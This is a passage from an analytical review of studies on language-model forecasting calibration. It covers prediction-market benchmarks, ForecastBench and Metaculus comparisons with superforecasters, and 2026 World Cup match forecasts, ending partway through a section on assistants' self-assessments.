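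*ConfidenceBench* (2026), a test of 15 models on 200 private multiple-choice questions, found that more reasoning effort generally improved calibration. In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026), models filled in gaps in proofs and rated their confidence. At the highest confidence level, GPT-5.2's confidence differed from its accuracy by only 0.008, compared with 0.05 for Claude Opus 4.5. A model can check a proof but not next month's news, so this result is weak evidence about forecasting, though it is evidence against the idea that long reasoning makes GPT-5.2 overconfident about everything.

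Two studies from 2025 did find harm. *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* compared models' confidence in statements about climate and health with experts' confidence, and found that larger reasoning budgets made models overconfident. However, this comparison measures how closely models match experts' confidence, rather than whether they are right as often as they expect to be.

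*Reasoning about Uncertainty* (2025) reports that going from low to high reasoning raised ECE by 7 percentage points for OpenAI's o3-mini and by 2 for a Claude model. Part of its analysis covers only questions that models got wrong at every level of reasoning. Accuracy on these questions is zero by definition, so any increase in confidence makes calibration look worse. The selection also leaves out every question where longer reasoning corrected a wrong answer.

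*Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (2025) suggests a way to reconcile these results. Reasoning models were better calibrated than similar models without reasoning, but forcing them to reason for longer did not reliably improve their calibration. Longer reasoning probably helps when it turns up new considerations and can hurt when the model only repeats its first argument.

### Prophet Arena: the same exchange with news and prices

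Models can be much better calibrated on Kalshi questions when they have current information. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) describes Prophet Arena, a live test that gives every model the same news articles and the latest market prices. Its published results cover 1,367 events that resolved before 11 October 2025, and newer models have since replaced the ones tested.

| Forecaster (to October 2025) | Brier score | ECE | Average payout per $1 bet |
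|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.184 | 0.042 | $0.94 |
| Market price | 0.187 | 0.069 | $0.90 |
| Grok 4 | 0.189 | 0.043 | $0.86 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.194 | 0.041 | $0.91 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.197 | 0.067 | $0.88 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.219 | 0.060 | $0.81 |

GPT-5 and the market had nearly the same Brier score, and the difference is well within the margin of error. All five models had a lower ECE than the market. The average event had about 53 contracts, so many must have been on unlikely outcomes, where thin trading may have made prices less reliable. The models' advantage was too small to make money. Betting a dollar in each market on the side GPT-5 considered better value would have returned an average of 94 cents per bet.

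Because the models were shown the market price, these scores mainly reflect whether their changes to it helped or hurt. Yang and colleagues describe the models as more conservative than the market because they gave most outcomes that later happened probabilities below the market price. But a model that gives every outcome a lower probability would do the same. Evidence of conservatism would also require the models to give higher probabilities than the market to outcomes that didn't happen.

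Lead time also mattered. Several models beat the market when they forecast well ahead of the outcome, but the market was more accurate in the final hours, when prices respond very quickly to breaking news. Yang and colleagues therefore excluded forecasts made within three hours of the outcome from their main results.

### ForecastBench and the superforecasters

ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares models with superforecasters, people whom tournament organisers selected for their exceptional records. Each round has 500 yes/no questions. Half come from forecasting platforms and prediction markets, and half from data series (for example, whether a measure of expected inflation will have risen by a certain date). Scores are adjusted for difficulty because forecasters answer different questions.

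In October 2025, superforecasters were still ahead of language models. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger reported in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that superforecasters had an adjusted Brier score of 0.081, compared with 0.101 for the best model, GPT-4.5. The general public's median forecast had fallen from second place a year earlier to 22nd. Bastani and colleagues estimated that models would catch up with superforecasters in November 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028.

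By July 2026 the best systems had probably matched superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The top system, from the forecasting company Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for news and combines the forecasts of several models. It had a p-value of 0.41 on a test of whether it was as accurate as superforecasters. Entries from xAI and Google DeepMind had p-values of 0.14 to 0.16. These values mean that the data can't distinguish the systems from superforecasters, which is weaker than showing that they are equally accurate.

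Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters made their predictions in July 2024, mostly alone, and that a statistical adjustment has to link those forecasts to questions from 2026. Good Judgment has an interest in the outcome because it sells superforecasters' predictions. But the Forecasting Research Institute lists the same weakness among its caveats, and it planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

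Good Judgment also examines how much the systems just repeat market prices. On the main leaderboard, participants receive each market question with a price from ten days before the forecast is due. GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with these prices and matched them exactly in 26 of 122 cases.

In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) calculated the score a forecaster would get by copying the market price. ForecastBench now publishes its results as an index, 100 × (1 − √Brier), in which higher is better and always answering 50% scores 50. The table shows the results for market questions as of 11 August 2026, with the equivalent Brier scores.

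| Forecaster | Index | Adjusted Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Models with a standard prompt and no price | 51.5 | 0.235 |
| The same models, given the price | 68.1 | 0.102 |
| Copying the price | 70.9 | 0.085 |
| Superforecasters (July 2024) | 75.6 | 0.060 |
| Cassi AI | 76.6 | 0.055 |

Without the market price, models using a standard prompt and no search did barely better than a constant forecast of 50%. They did far better when given the price, but would have scored even higher by repeating it. Of the 527 forecasters Dominus tested, 442 did significantly worse than the market.

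Only Cassi and the superforecasters did clearly better than the market price, with p-values of 0.004 and 0.017. Neither result is significant after correcting for the 527 forecasters tested. Dominus argues that these two don't need the correction because other people had singled them out before the analysis. That seems reasonable, although Cassi first drew attention for its high score on many of the same questions. In any case, a system that only copied prices could not have scored 76.6.

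Good Judgment cites a third comparison, by the Financial Times, of forecasts of US interest-rate decisions since November 2024. An AI system matched the market, and superforecasters beat it. The AI system named market-based trackers as a main source in its explanations. In September 2025, superforecasters gave a rate cut a 100% chance, while the market was in the low 90s and the AI system was at one point below 90%. The cut happened, but this was only one decision.

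### Live contests with professional forecasters

Metaculus' tournaments avoid both problems with ForecastBench's comparison, because professional forecasters answer the same questions at the same time as the bots, and the bots can't see the professionals' forecasts. The main result compares the combined forecast of ten professionals with that of the ten best bots, which Metaculus picks using other questions. A score of zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the professionals did better.

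| Tournament | Bot team's score |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), published on 1 December, reports the newest result, which showed no significant difference between the teams (p = 0.935). The professionals' advantage had been significant in three of the four tournaments in 2024 and 2025. The spring result had a 95% interval from −4.9 to 2.4 on 99 questions, so a small advantage for either side is still quite possible.

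Individual professionals remain slightly ahead of individual bots. In the summer, professionals took the top four places and six of the top ten, down from nine of the top ten in the spring. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reported that AI systems held five of the top ten places, including first, in a separate contest, the Metaculus Cup, on 20 August 2026.

These results are for specialised systems, and a general model with a simple prompt does less well. In the spring tournament, only one bot using Metaculus' standard prompt reached the top 20, and it ran GPT-5.1. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, estimated in November that general models were about six months behind the specialised systems and would match the best humans by the end of the year. Metaculus' *FutureEval* estimates that a good surrounding system is worth about nine months of progress in the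 underlying model. Winning bots used an average of about 1.7 research sources, compared with 1.0 for the others.

Good scores in these contests are only indirect evidence of calibration, because they also reflect discrimination. Most winning bots average several forecasts, recalibrate the result and cap extreme probabilities, so even a well-calibrated bot may contain an overconfident model. *Do Your Own Research* (October 2026) reports calibration for general models that could search for evidence on market questions. A small open model that its researchers had trained on resolved questions had the lowest ECE, at 0.128, and all the leading general models in the comparison, including Claude Opus 4.5, had higher ECEs. An ECE above 0.1 is therefore still normal for current models on questions of this kind.

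### How news and subject matter change the forecasts

Market prices improve forecasts more reliably than news does. On 100 Prophet Arena events, models given only the market price did almost as well as models given news articles as well, although the articles made forecast quality less variable. Before training, the open model in *Do Your Own Research* had an ECE of 0.099 when it could see the market price, 0.185 with search but no price, and 0.170 with neither. Searching for evidence did not by itself make the model well calibrated.

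News can even make forecasts worse. Karkar and Chopra (2026), in *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, asked four models (GPT-5, GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1) 150 questions from the first seven months of 2025, with and without up to ten news extracts from before the question opened. The table gives the four models' average accuracy and the Brier score of GPT-5, the newest.

| Subject | Accuracy without news | Accuracy with news | GPT-5 Brier without news | GPT-5 Brier with news |
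|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geopolitics | 85% | 80% | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| Technology | 68% | 58% | 0.24 | 0.23 |
| Politics | 67% | 68% | 0.21 | 0.18 |
| Entertainment | 63% | 49% | 0.24 | 0.27 |
| Sports | 52% | 59% | 0.28 | 0.23 |
| Finance | 47% | 59% | 0.26 | 0.23 |

News improved forecasts about finance and sports but worsened them for entertainment and technology. It seems to have helped the newest model, GPT-5, the most. GPT-5's accuracy across all subjects rose from 63% to 66%, while the other three models' accuracy fell by two to four points.

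The models' explanations show how news misled them. One question was whether US tariffs on China would be above 150% by the end of June. Without news, a model answered no with 85% confidence because such policies move slowly. When given headlines that said a rise to 150% was likely, it answered yes with 65% confidence. Another question was whether applications for MATS, an academic programme, would open in March. The news search mostly returned articles about the Mid-America Trucking Show, which has the same initials, and the model changed its correct answer to a wrong one.

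Each subject had only 25 questions, so the standard error of each model's accuracy is about 10 percentage points. Karkar and Chopra also report ECEs for each subject, mostly between 0.1 and 0.4, but a perfectly calibrated forecaster could easily have an ECE of 0.15 or more with 25 forecasts. Some of the Brier scores have the same problem as KalshiBench's. GPT-4.1 answered 88% of the geopolitics questions correctly without news but had a Brier score of 0.40. If its numbers had always been on the same side of 50% as its answers, the score could not have been above 0.34, so it must sometimes have given its confidence in "no" where the scoring expected the probability of "yes".

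In KalshiBench, Claude was right on 79% of the 47 entertainment questions and 76% of the 83 sports questions. It was right on 36% of the 11 cryptocurrency questions, but its Brier score of 0.240 was slightly better than the 0.25 it would have got by always saying 50%, because it mostly avoided extreme forecasts. On the 19 "mentions" questions, which ask whether someone will say a particular word, it was right 53% of the time but had a worse Brier score of 0.357, so it must have been very confident about some of its wrong answers.

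The differences between subjects are not consistent across studies. Sports was one of Claude's better subjects in KalshiBench, but one of the worst for all four models Karkar and Chopra tested when the models had no news. A label like "sports" covers both whether a heavy favourite will win and whether two equal teams will draw, so the choice of questions probably matters more than the subject.

How close the market price is to 0% or 100% may be a better guide to how much a forecaster can add. About half of ForecastBench's market questions had a price within 5 percentage points of 0% or 100%, and Dominus found that forecasters did best relative to the market when its price was near 50%. *Do Your Own Research* likewise found the largest benefit from training on 104 questions with prices between 30% and 70%. Markets are also more reliable in some areas than others. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective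 Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) described a study of about a million questions and contracts on four platforms, which found that collective forecasts generally matched how often events happened but were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas.

Results also depend on the type of question. On ForecastBench, AI systems matched superforecasters on questions from data series in May 2026, before they did so on market questions. Looking up many past values helps with data questions, and models do this quickly. In Metaculus' spring tournament, the bot team beat the professionals by 3.5 points on 21 numerical questions but lost by 2.5 on 63 yes/no questions and by 5.0 on 9 multiple-choice questions. With so few questions, the ranking of the three types could be due to chance, but a year earlier the bots had lost by at least 14 points on all of them.

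## World Cup 2026: whether models overrate favourites and home teams

Language models forecast the 2026 World Cup matches about as well as the betting odds did. They nearly always picked the favourite, and they were sometimes badly wrong about the same matches, but their forecasts don't show that they overrate favourites. If anything, favourites won slightly more often than the models forecast. There is little evidence on whether models overrate home teams, because most World Cup matches take place on neutral ground.

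### How the studies collected their forecasts

The tournament ran from 11 June to 19 July 2026 in the United States, Canada and Mexico, with 48 teams and 104 matches. The models made all their forecasts before kick-off, so they couldn't have learned the results in training.

Schröder and colleagues collected the most forecasts, 8,736 from seven models. Each model forecast every match three times (before that stage of the tournament, a day before kick-off and two hours before), with and without web search. Half the prompts asked for the score first and half for the probabilities first, but the order made no measurable difference to the Brier score. Ding and colleagues collected one forecast per match from each of four assistants with web search.

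*WorldCupArena* (Wang, Gui and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 systems. Nine received a prepared package of news, statistics and odds, and four searched for their own evidence. *WorldCup Arena* (Wang, Bian and colleagues, 2026), a separate study, gave six models web search and a file on each team, and asked for a single pick instead of probabilities. *AI World Cup 2026* (Shianifar and Faiud, 2026) asked ten assistants to forecast the whole tournament once, before it began.

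The table shows how often the models' top picks were right, and how often the market's favourite won in the same study's data.

| Study | Systems | Top pick right | Market favourite right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schröder and colleagues (two hours before, with search) | 7 | 60–66% | 63.5% |
| Ding and colleagues | 4 | 65–68% | 68.3% |
| Wang, Bian and colleagues | 6 | 62–66% | 64.4% |
| Wang, Gui and colleagues | 13 | 59–71% | 65.4% (Polymarket), 68.3% (BetVictor) |
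| Shianifar and Faiud (72 group matches) | 10 | 58–64% | not reported |

Picking the favourite every time would have done as well as most of the models. So would choosing the most common pick among a group of football fans, which was right 69.7% of the time in the data of Wang, Gui and colleagues. The 13 systems in that study did not all forecast the same matches, so small differences between them mean little.

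### Calibration of the match forecasts

Schröder and colleagues found no consistent bias. They averaged the seven models' probabilities for each match, then split the forecasts for each outcome (home win, draw or away win) into five groups of about equal size. The observed frequencies broadly followed the forecast probabilities, and the deviations were not all in the same direction. If the models had overrated favourites, strong home teams and strong away teams would both have won less often than forecast.

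This test could have missed a moderate bias. Each group contains only about 21 matches' worth of results, so chance alone can easily produce a gap of 10 percentage points.

The four assistants in the study by Ding and colleagues were underconfident about their top picks. Their observed frequencies were all higher than their stated probabilities, so each assistant's expected calibration error (ECE) is the gap between its share of correct picks and the average probability it gave its top picks. Subtracting the ECE from the share of correct picks gives that average probability.

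| Assistant | Top pick right | ECE | Average probability for top pick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 66.4% | 0.116 | about 55% |
| ChatGPT (GPT-5.5) | 68.3% | 0.111 | about 57% |
| Grok | 68.3% | 0.097 | about 59% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65.4% | 0.068 | about 59% |

The standard error for 104 matches is nearly 5 points, so Claude's gap of almost 12 points is larger than chance would usually produce, but Gemini's 7-point gap is not. All four models were underconfident, but this agreement adds little evidence because they made the same pick in 92% of matches.

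The studies also seem to count the results differently. Ding and colleagues recorded 71 wins for the market's favourite, but Schröder and colleagues recorded only 66. The market's Brier score was 0.469 in the first study and 0.498 in the second, even though the second used closing odds, which should be at least as accurate as the opening odds used in the first. Changing about four of the favourites' wins to draws would be enough to produce the difference in Brier scores.

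Extra time may be part of the explanation. All these forecasts are meant to predict the score after 90 minutes, but a favourite can draw over 90 minutes and then win in extra time. Neither the final nor the third-place match ended as a draw, yet Wang, Bian and colleagues count one of the two as a draw after 90 minutes. The two sets of odds may also have had different favourites in close matches. If the lower count of favourites' wins is right, the assistants' underconfidence shrinks to between 2 and 7 points, which could well be due to chance.

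### Stated confidence in AI World Cup

Shianifar and Faiud found the opposite error. The ten assistants they tested stated an average confidence of 66.7% but picked the right result in 59.7% of group matches, which looks like overconfidence of 7 percentage points. Mistral Medium 3.5 had one of the largest gaps (73% confidence, 60% right), while GPT-5.5 had almost none (63% for both).

This is weak evidence of miscalibration. The standard error for one assistant over 72 matches is nearly 6 percentage points, and averaging ten assistants doesn't reduce it much if they mostly make the same picks. Each assistant also gave only one confidence value, attached to a predicted score, which may not represent the chance of picking the right result. If it represents the chance of the exact score, the assistants were far too confident, because only 10% of the scores were right. Shianifar and Faiud warn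 against treating these figures as a complete calibration analysis.

They also report that confidence was unrelated to accuracy, with a correlation of −0.06. This correlation compares averages for the ten assistants, whose accuracy hardly differed. Six got 42 of the 72 results right, and the best got 46. The correlation doesn't show whether an assistant was right more often about the matches on which it was more confident.

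Schröder and colleagues tested this by ranking each model's forecasts by its stated confidence. The top pick was right 49.8% of the time in the least confident group and 73.1% in the most confident group, and the average Brier score improved from 0.620 to 0.423 between the two. Stated confidence therefore helped identify which matches were easier to forecast, even though the numbers were not calibrated probabilities. Much of that usefulness probably comes from recognising heavy favourites, which the odds also identify.

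### The case that models overrate favourites

The most striking evidence comes from matches that every system got wrong. All 13 systems in *WorldCupArena* predicted that Spain would beat Cape Verde by three or four goals, but the match ended 0–0. The table lists other examples from the same study and from the four assistants.

| Match | Result | Forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Spain–Cape Verde | 0–0 | All 13 systems picked Spain: seven said 4–0 and six said 3–0 |
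| Netherlands–Japan | 2–2 | All 13 picked the Netherlands, and 12 of them said 2–1 |
| France–England (third place) | 4–6 | All 13 picked France |
| Brazil–Norway | 1–2 | All four assistants picked Brazil |
| United States–Belgium | 1–4 | All four assistants picked the United States |
| France–Spain | Spain won | All four assistants picked France |

Ding and colleagues list eight matches that all four assistants got wrong, and in each one the assistants had picked the favourite. Four of the eight were draws that went to penalties. The assistants must have shared at least 28 misses in total, because each was wrong about 33 to 36 matches and all four made the same pick in 96 of the 104. The list probably covers only the knockout rounds, where each assistant got nine matches wrong.

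Forecasts of the whole tournament also leaned towards famous teams. Schröder and colleagues asked their seven models to predict each group's winner under four conditions, which gave 28 answers per group. All 28 named Portugal in a group that Colombia won. For the tournament winner, 18 of the 28 answers named France and five named Spain, which won. All 13 systems in *WorldCupArena* predicted the same four semi-finalists, including Brazil but not England, which reached the semi-finals.

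In the last four matches (the semi-finals, third-place match and final), no favourite won within 90 minutes. The six models that Wang, Bian and colleagues tested were right only 8% of the time on these matches, although they had more information about the teams than at any earlier stage.

One reasonable conclusion from these results is that models give too much weight to reputation and squad quality, and too little to how often a weaker team gets a draw by defending. The assistants often gave this explanation when asked about their mistakes.

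### Why missed favourites are not evidence of bias

A forecaster that always picks the favourite is wrong only when a favourite fails to win. If it gives every favourite a 60% chance and is perfectly calibrated, it will still get about 42 of 104 matches wrong. A list of its misses therefore can't show whether it overrates favourites, underrates them or rates them correctly.

The six models in *WorldCup Arena* picked the bookmaker's favourite in 86% to 90% of matches, and most of their other picks must have been draws. They hardly ever picked the weaker team to win, so they had few chances to be wrong by backing a weaker team that then failed to win.

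Showing that a forecaster overrates favourites requires comparing how often they fail to win with how often its probabilities imply they will. The market gave Spain an 89.1% chance of beating Cape Verde, which left about an 11% chance of a draw or loss. Among ten favourites with the same chance, the probability that at least one fails to win is more than two-thirds, so one miss doesn't show overconfidence. The predicted scores of 3–0 and 4–0 don't show it either, because a model's most likely score can still have a low probability.

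If the 13 systems rely on similar information, their shared mistake should count as roughly one failure instead of 13, because one surprising result makes them all wrong at once. Choosing the last four matches also makes the models look worse than they did earlier in the tournament. In the round of 32, favourites won 13 of the 16 matches and the models were right 86.5% of the time.

Favourites also won more often than their odds implied at this tournament. Ding and colleagues found that teams with a market probability near 48% won 62% of the time, and teams near 62% won 78% of the time. Heavy favourites, at around 81%, won about as often as expected. In *WorldCupArena*, which used different odds, the systems correctly predicted 55.4% of matches where the market gave no result more than a 50% chance, which also suggests that slight favourites did well.

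The favourite-longshot bias explains only a small part of these gaps. For a match with probabilities of 62%, 22% and 16%, the corrections fitted by Goto and colleagues raise the favourite's probability to between 64% and 66%, far short of 78%. Luck is a better explanation for most of the rest. Even if each of the three groups contained a third of the matches, chance would typically produce gaps of about 8 points. Counting some draws as favourites' wins would also widen the gaps.

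If favourites did unusually well at this tournament by luck, a model that overrated them by a few points might look calibrated, or even underconfident. Comparing the models with the betting odds partly avoids this problem, because both are judged against the same results. In Ding and colleagues' data, each assistant's probabilities for the first-listed team had a correlation of 0.97 to 0.99 with the market's. The probabilities were also close to the market's in size, so the assistants can't have rated favourites much more highly than bookmakers did. The correlation alone wouldn't show this, because probabilities that are all too extreme can still correlate almost perfectly with the market's.

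### Draws

The six models in *WorldCup Arena* had to make a single pick for each match, and each predicted between 8 and 14 draws, far fewer than the 27 that occurred. Wang, Bian and colleagues see this as a sign that models are reluctant to commit to draws.

But a good forecaster should rarely pick a draw. In an even match, the probabilities might be 38% for one team, 27% for a draw and 35% for the other. The draw is the least likely result, even though more than a quarter of such matches will end in one. Someone who wants to be right as often as possible should pick the likelier team every time.

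The probabilities are a fairer test. The models in the study by Schröder and colleagues gave draws an average probability of 24.7%, or about 26 draws over the tournament, while the study counted 29, or 27.9%. The models may have underrated draws slightly, but the 95% interval for the difference includes zero, running from 12.5 points too low to 4.9 points too high. The four assistants gave draws 22.7% to 23.8% on average, almost the same as the bookmakers' 22.9%, so if the assistants underrated draws, the bookmakers did too.

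When Schröder and colleagues changed the prompt to ask for probabilities first, the models predicted a drawn score 4 percentage points more often, but their average probability for a draw fell by 0.2 points. The number of draws in a model's predicted scores is therefore a poor measure of the probability it assigns to a draw.

### Home advantage

The World Cup provides very little evidence about home advantage because only the United States, Canada and Mexico could play in their own countries. In other matches, "home team" usually means the team listed first, so Schröder and colleagues' finding of no consistent bias in home-win probabilities is mostly about first-listed teams.

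The three hosts played nine group matches in total, plus a few in the knockout rounds. With nine matches, the standard error of the share of wins is about 16 percentage points, so we could detect only a very large bias. All four assistants wrongly picked the United States over Belgium, but the United States was also the favourite, and one match isn't enough to distinguish a bias towards hosts from bad luck.

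A model could still wrongly treat the first-listed team as the home team when a match is on neutral ground. Schröder and colleagues' prompt labels the teams "Home/listed first team" and "Away/listed second team" and gives the venue when known, but not whether it is neutral. Wang, Bian and colleagues told their models whether each match was on neutral ground.

One could test for this error, even without match results, by asking a language model about the same match with the teams in both orders. If its probability for Spain changed when Spain was listed second instead of first, the difference would directly measure its bias towards the first-listed team. None of the World Cup studies reports this test. *Predicting the 2026 FIFA World Cup with Sufficient Dimension Reduction* (2026), which describes a conventional statistical model, treats every World Cup match as neutral and averages the forecasts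 from both orders so that the order can't affect the final forecast.

League matches would be a much better test of real home advantage, but no published study appears to compare language models' probabilities for home wins in the Premier League, the Bundesliga, the NFL or the NBA with both results and betting odds. There is therefore no good evidence yet on whether models overrate home teams or rate them correctly.

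The size of real home advantage suggests how much data such a study would need. Csurilla and Csató (2026), in *Match forecasts in UEFA club competitions*, examined 1,394 matches in the two main European club competitions between 2020 and 2025. Home teams outscored visitors by an average of 0.37 goals. Home and away teams had almost equal strength ratings on average, so the difference wasn't due to stronger teams playing at home more often. The figure is probably a little low for normal conditions, because about 300 of the matches took place under Covid attendance restrictions, when home advantage was weaker.

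At the World Cup's average of 2.9 goals per match, a simple goal model estimates that a 0.37-goal home advantage raises an average team's chance of winning from about 38% to 46%. A forecasting model that overestimated this effect by half would give such home teams about a 50% chance, 4 points too high. An error of that size would reach twice its standard error after about 600 matches.

Schröder and colleagues planned to extend their benchmark to the Spanish, English and German top divisions from August 2026. Together these leagues play 1,066 matches a season, enough to detect an error of about 3 points in either direction.

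### Why the models agree so closely

In the study by Schröder and colleagues, the seven models' probabilities for the same matches had an average pairwise correlation of 0.943, and the lowest for any pair was 0.903. Averaging the seven forecasts improved the Brier score by only 0.0047 compared with the models' average score. This improvement equals the average squared distance between the models' probabilities and their mean, added over the three possible match outcomes, so a typical probability differed from the mean by about 4 percentage points.

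Some of this agreement would arise among any competent forecasters, because matches differ so much in how one-sided they are. Everyone who knows football gives Spain a high chance against Cape Verde and a much lower one against France, so two good forecasters who had never shared information would still give highly correlated probabilities.

Reading the same betting odds could explain more of it. Models' explanations mentioned odds or markets 60 percentage points more often with web search than without it. Among the four assistants Ding and colleagues tested, Claude cited the market in every forecast and ChatGPT in 92%.

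However, models agree almost as closely without looking anything up. Schröder and colleagues found no detectable difference in how far apart the models' probabilities were with and without web search (p = 0.59). In the study by Ding and colleagues, Gemini cited the market in only 12% of its forecasts, yet its probabilities had a correlation of about 0.97 with the odds. Models learn from similar text, including years of results, rankings and match previews, and this seems to be enough for them to rate most teams similarly.

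Varghese, Bickmann and Sandmann (2026), in *Information Specialization and Constrained Synthesis in Multi-Agent LLM Forecasting*, ran Gemini 3.1 Pro in two roles for the last 56 matches, one using statistics and the other using news, and told it not to use betting odds in either role. In each role, the model gave the three most likely scores and their probabilities. The two roles shared at least two of their three scores in 50 of the 56 matches. In 52 matches, the combined scores from both roles included at least two of the three that bookmakers considered most likely.

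The forecasts were about as good as the market's on a measure that gives credit for near misses, weighted by the stated probability. The news version scored 1.066, the market 1.033 and the statistics version 1.009, while a fixed forecast based on common football scorelines scored 0.607. The news version gave its three predicted scorelines a combined probability of 38.6% on average, and one of them was right in 41.1% of matches. The statistics version gave its three 38.2%, and one was right in 35.7%. Both gaps are smaller than the standard error for 56 matches, which is more than 6 points, so both versions are consistent with good calibration.

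This is suggestive evidence that models can reach forecasts similar to the market's without copying them, but the ban was only an instruction in the prompt. Match previews often quote odds or repeat the opinions behind them, so the news version could easily have picked up the market's view indirectly.

### What copying the odds means for calibration

A model that copied the market's probabilities would be as well calibrated as the market. Its forecasts would be useful, but they wouldn't show whether it can judge uncertainty for itself. It might be badly calibrated on a question that has no market, such as whether a program it wrote will work.

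A model that copies betting odds also copies the market's errors, including any favourite-longshot bias. It will look underconfident, as the four assistants did, in any tournament where favourites win more often than the odds imply. If it also moves the copied probabilities closer together to be cautious, it will be more underconfident than the market. Claude may have done this, since it cited the odds every time but gave its top picks the lowest average probability of the four.

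Schröder and colleagues compared closing odds with forecasts that models made two hours before kick-off using web search. The forecasts added little to the information in the odds.

| Forecaster | Brier score | Top pick right |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.497 | 63.5% |
| Closing odds | 0.498 | 63.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.500 | 64.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.506 | 63.5% |
| Average of the seven models | 0.507 | 64.4% |
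| Grok 4.3 | 0.511 | 62.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.517 | 61.5% |
| Mistral Large | 0.518 | 65.9% |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 0.529 | 60.1% |

Gemini's lead over the odds is only 0.001, with a 95% interval from −0.006 to 0.008. Mistral had the most correct picks but the second-worst Brier score, so the number of correct picks is a poor measure of the quality of the probabilities. The odds reflected up to two more hours of news than the models' forecasts, including the announced line-ups, but this probably made little difference.

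The best test of a model's own judgment is whether it does better than the market where the two disagree. There is no sign that the models did so at the World Cup. The average of the seven models did slightly worse than the odds, so their shared departures from the odds did not help. Among the four assistants, the eight matches without a unanimous pick were all close to even in the market, and most bets against the favourite lost money. Ding and colleagues conclude that the assistants disagreed where the evidence was weakest, not where one had found something the others had missed.

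### What web search adds

Web search improved the forecasts slightly. A day before kick-off, the models in the study by Schröder and colleagues had an average Brier score of 0.535 without search and 0.512 with it. The 95% interval for the improvement runs from 0.004 to 0.040. A uniform forecast scores 0.667, so the models achieved about 85% of their total improvement over it without search.

The benefit of searching ranged from almost nothing for Qwen to 0.035 for GPT-5.5. Models searched in 84.5% of the forecasts where they were allowed to, but one did so less than half the time. Forecasts made two hours before a match had Brier scores only 0.002 better than those made a day before, so late news about injuries and line-ups seems to have mattered little on average.

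Recent form, injuries and odds appeared much more often in the explanations from models with search. Any of these could have improved the forecasts, but the comparison doesn't show which did. Removing only the odds from the search results would help separate their effect from that of the other news.

Wang, Gui and colleagues found no reliable benefit from search, but their models without search received a prepared package of news and, when available, odds. The three models tested both ways scored 0.3 to 4.3 points lower out of 100 overall when they searched for themselves. These scores also cover line-ups, goal times and match statistics. On match results alone, the versions with search were right 2 to 4 percentage points more often, though not on exactly the same matches. Finding one's own evidence therefore seems about as good as receiving a prepared summary. The study did not compare search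 with having no evidence, so its findings are consistent with search being better than nothing.

Search may matter more for forecasts of the whole tournament, where a model must keep track of groups, qualifiers and a bracket. *Forecasting the FIFA World Cup 2026 with Large Language Models* (2026) reports that web access raised a score for the structural validity of such forecasts from 58.5 to 90.9 in tests with OpenAI's models and reduced invented facts by 79%. The study appeared before the tournament ended and had not yet compared the forecasts with the final results, so it does not show whether web access improved accuracy or calibration.

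## World Cup 2026: four assistants assess their own forecasts

After each World Cup match, Ding and colleagues told the four assistants the final score and asked them to assess their own forecasts. The assistants often concluded that they had rated the favourite too highly, even though their top picks had won more often than they forecast. After backing an outsider or a draw, Claude wrote more than two dozen times that it should have bet differently, yet it kept making such bets. Ding and colleagues did not analyse whether the self-assessments affected later forecasts, and Claude's probabilities show little sign that they did.

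### Brazil against Norway, from forecast to self-assessment

The researchers collected 414 self-assessments, all with the same fields, one for every forecast except two of Gemini's. Before Brazil played Norway, Claude gave Brazil 50%, a draw 27% and Norway 23%, and it staked $15 of virtual money on Norway. Norway won 2–1, and Claude assessed itself as follows.

| Field | Claude's answer |
|---|---|
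| Was the forecast correct? | Partially correct |
| Were the probabilities well calibrated? | Yes |
| Was it lucky or unlucky? | Lucky |
| What did it miss or underweight? | Brazil's depleted midfield, which let Haaland and Ødegaard dictate the game |
| What did it overweight? | Brazil's pedigree and defensive record |
| Would it bet differently? | No |
| Confidence, from 0 to 1 | 0.65 |

Claude's top pick, Brazil, lost, but its bet on Norway won $46.50. "Partially correct" and "lucky" make sense only if they also refer to that bet.

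The researchers supplied only the score, and Claude's account of the match fits the press reports poorly. According to AsiaOne's *Haaland scores twice against Brazil to send Norway into World Cup quarters* (2026), Norway's goalkeeper saved a Brazilian penalty in the 14th minute, and Haaland hardly touched the ball for long periods before scoring twice in roughly the last ten minutes. Andreas Schjelderup, a half-time substitute, set up both goals. Flashscore's *Haaland double sees Norway stun Brazil and reach World Cup quarters* describes several more important saves, including one after a mistake by Ødegaard nearly gave Brazil the lead.

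Claude may have been right about the midfield, since AsiaOne also says that Brazil missed the injured Lucas Paquetá. But if Brazil had scored the penalty and won, Claude would have had to draw a different lesson from the same forecast.

Claude also defended its bet as sound, although it was poor by Claude's own numbers. At the odds of 4.10 that the researchers used to settle the bet, Norway needed a 24.4% chance for it to break even, and Claude had given Norway 23%. Claude had put the market's probability for Norway at about 22% after removing the bookmaker's margin, and may not have accounted for bettors still having to pay that margin.

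### Does calling a wrong pick "incorrect" show self-knowledge?

The four assistants differed widely in how often they described a wrong top pick as "incorrect".

| Assistant | Wrong top picks | Called "incorrect" |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36 | 86% |
| Grok | 33 | 61% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 35 | 49% |
| ChatGPT (GPT-5.5) | 33 | 36% |

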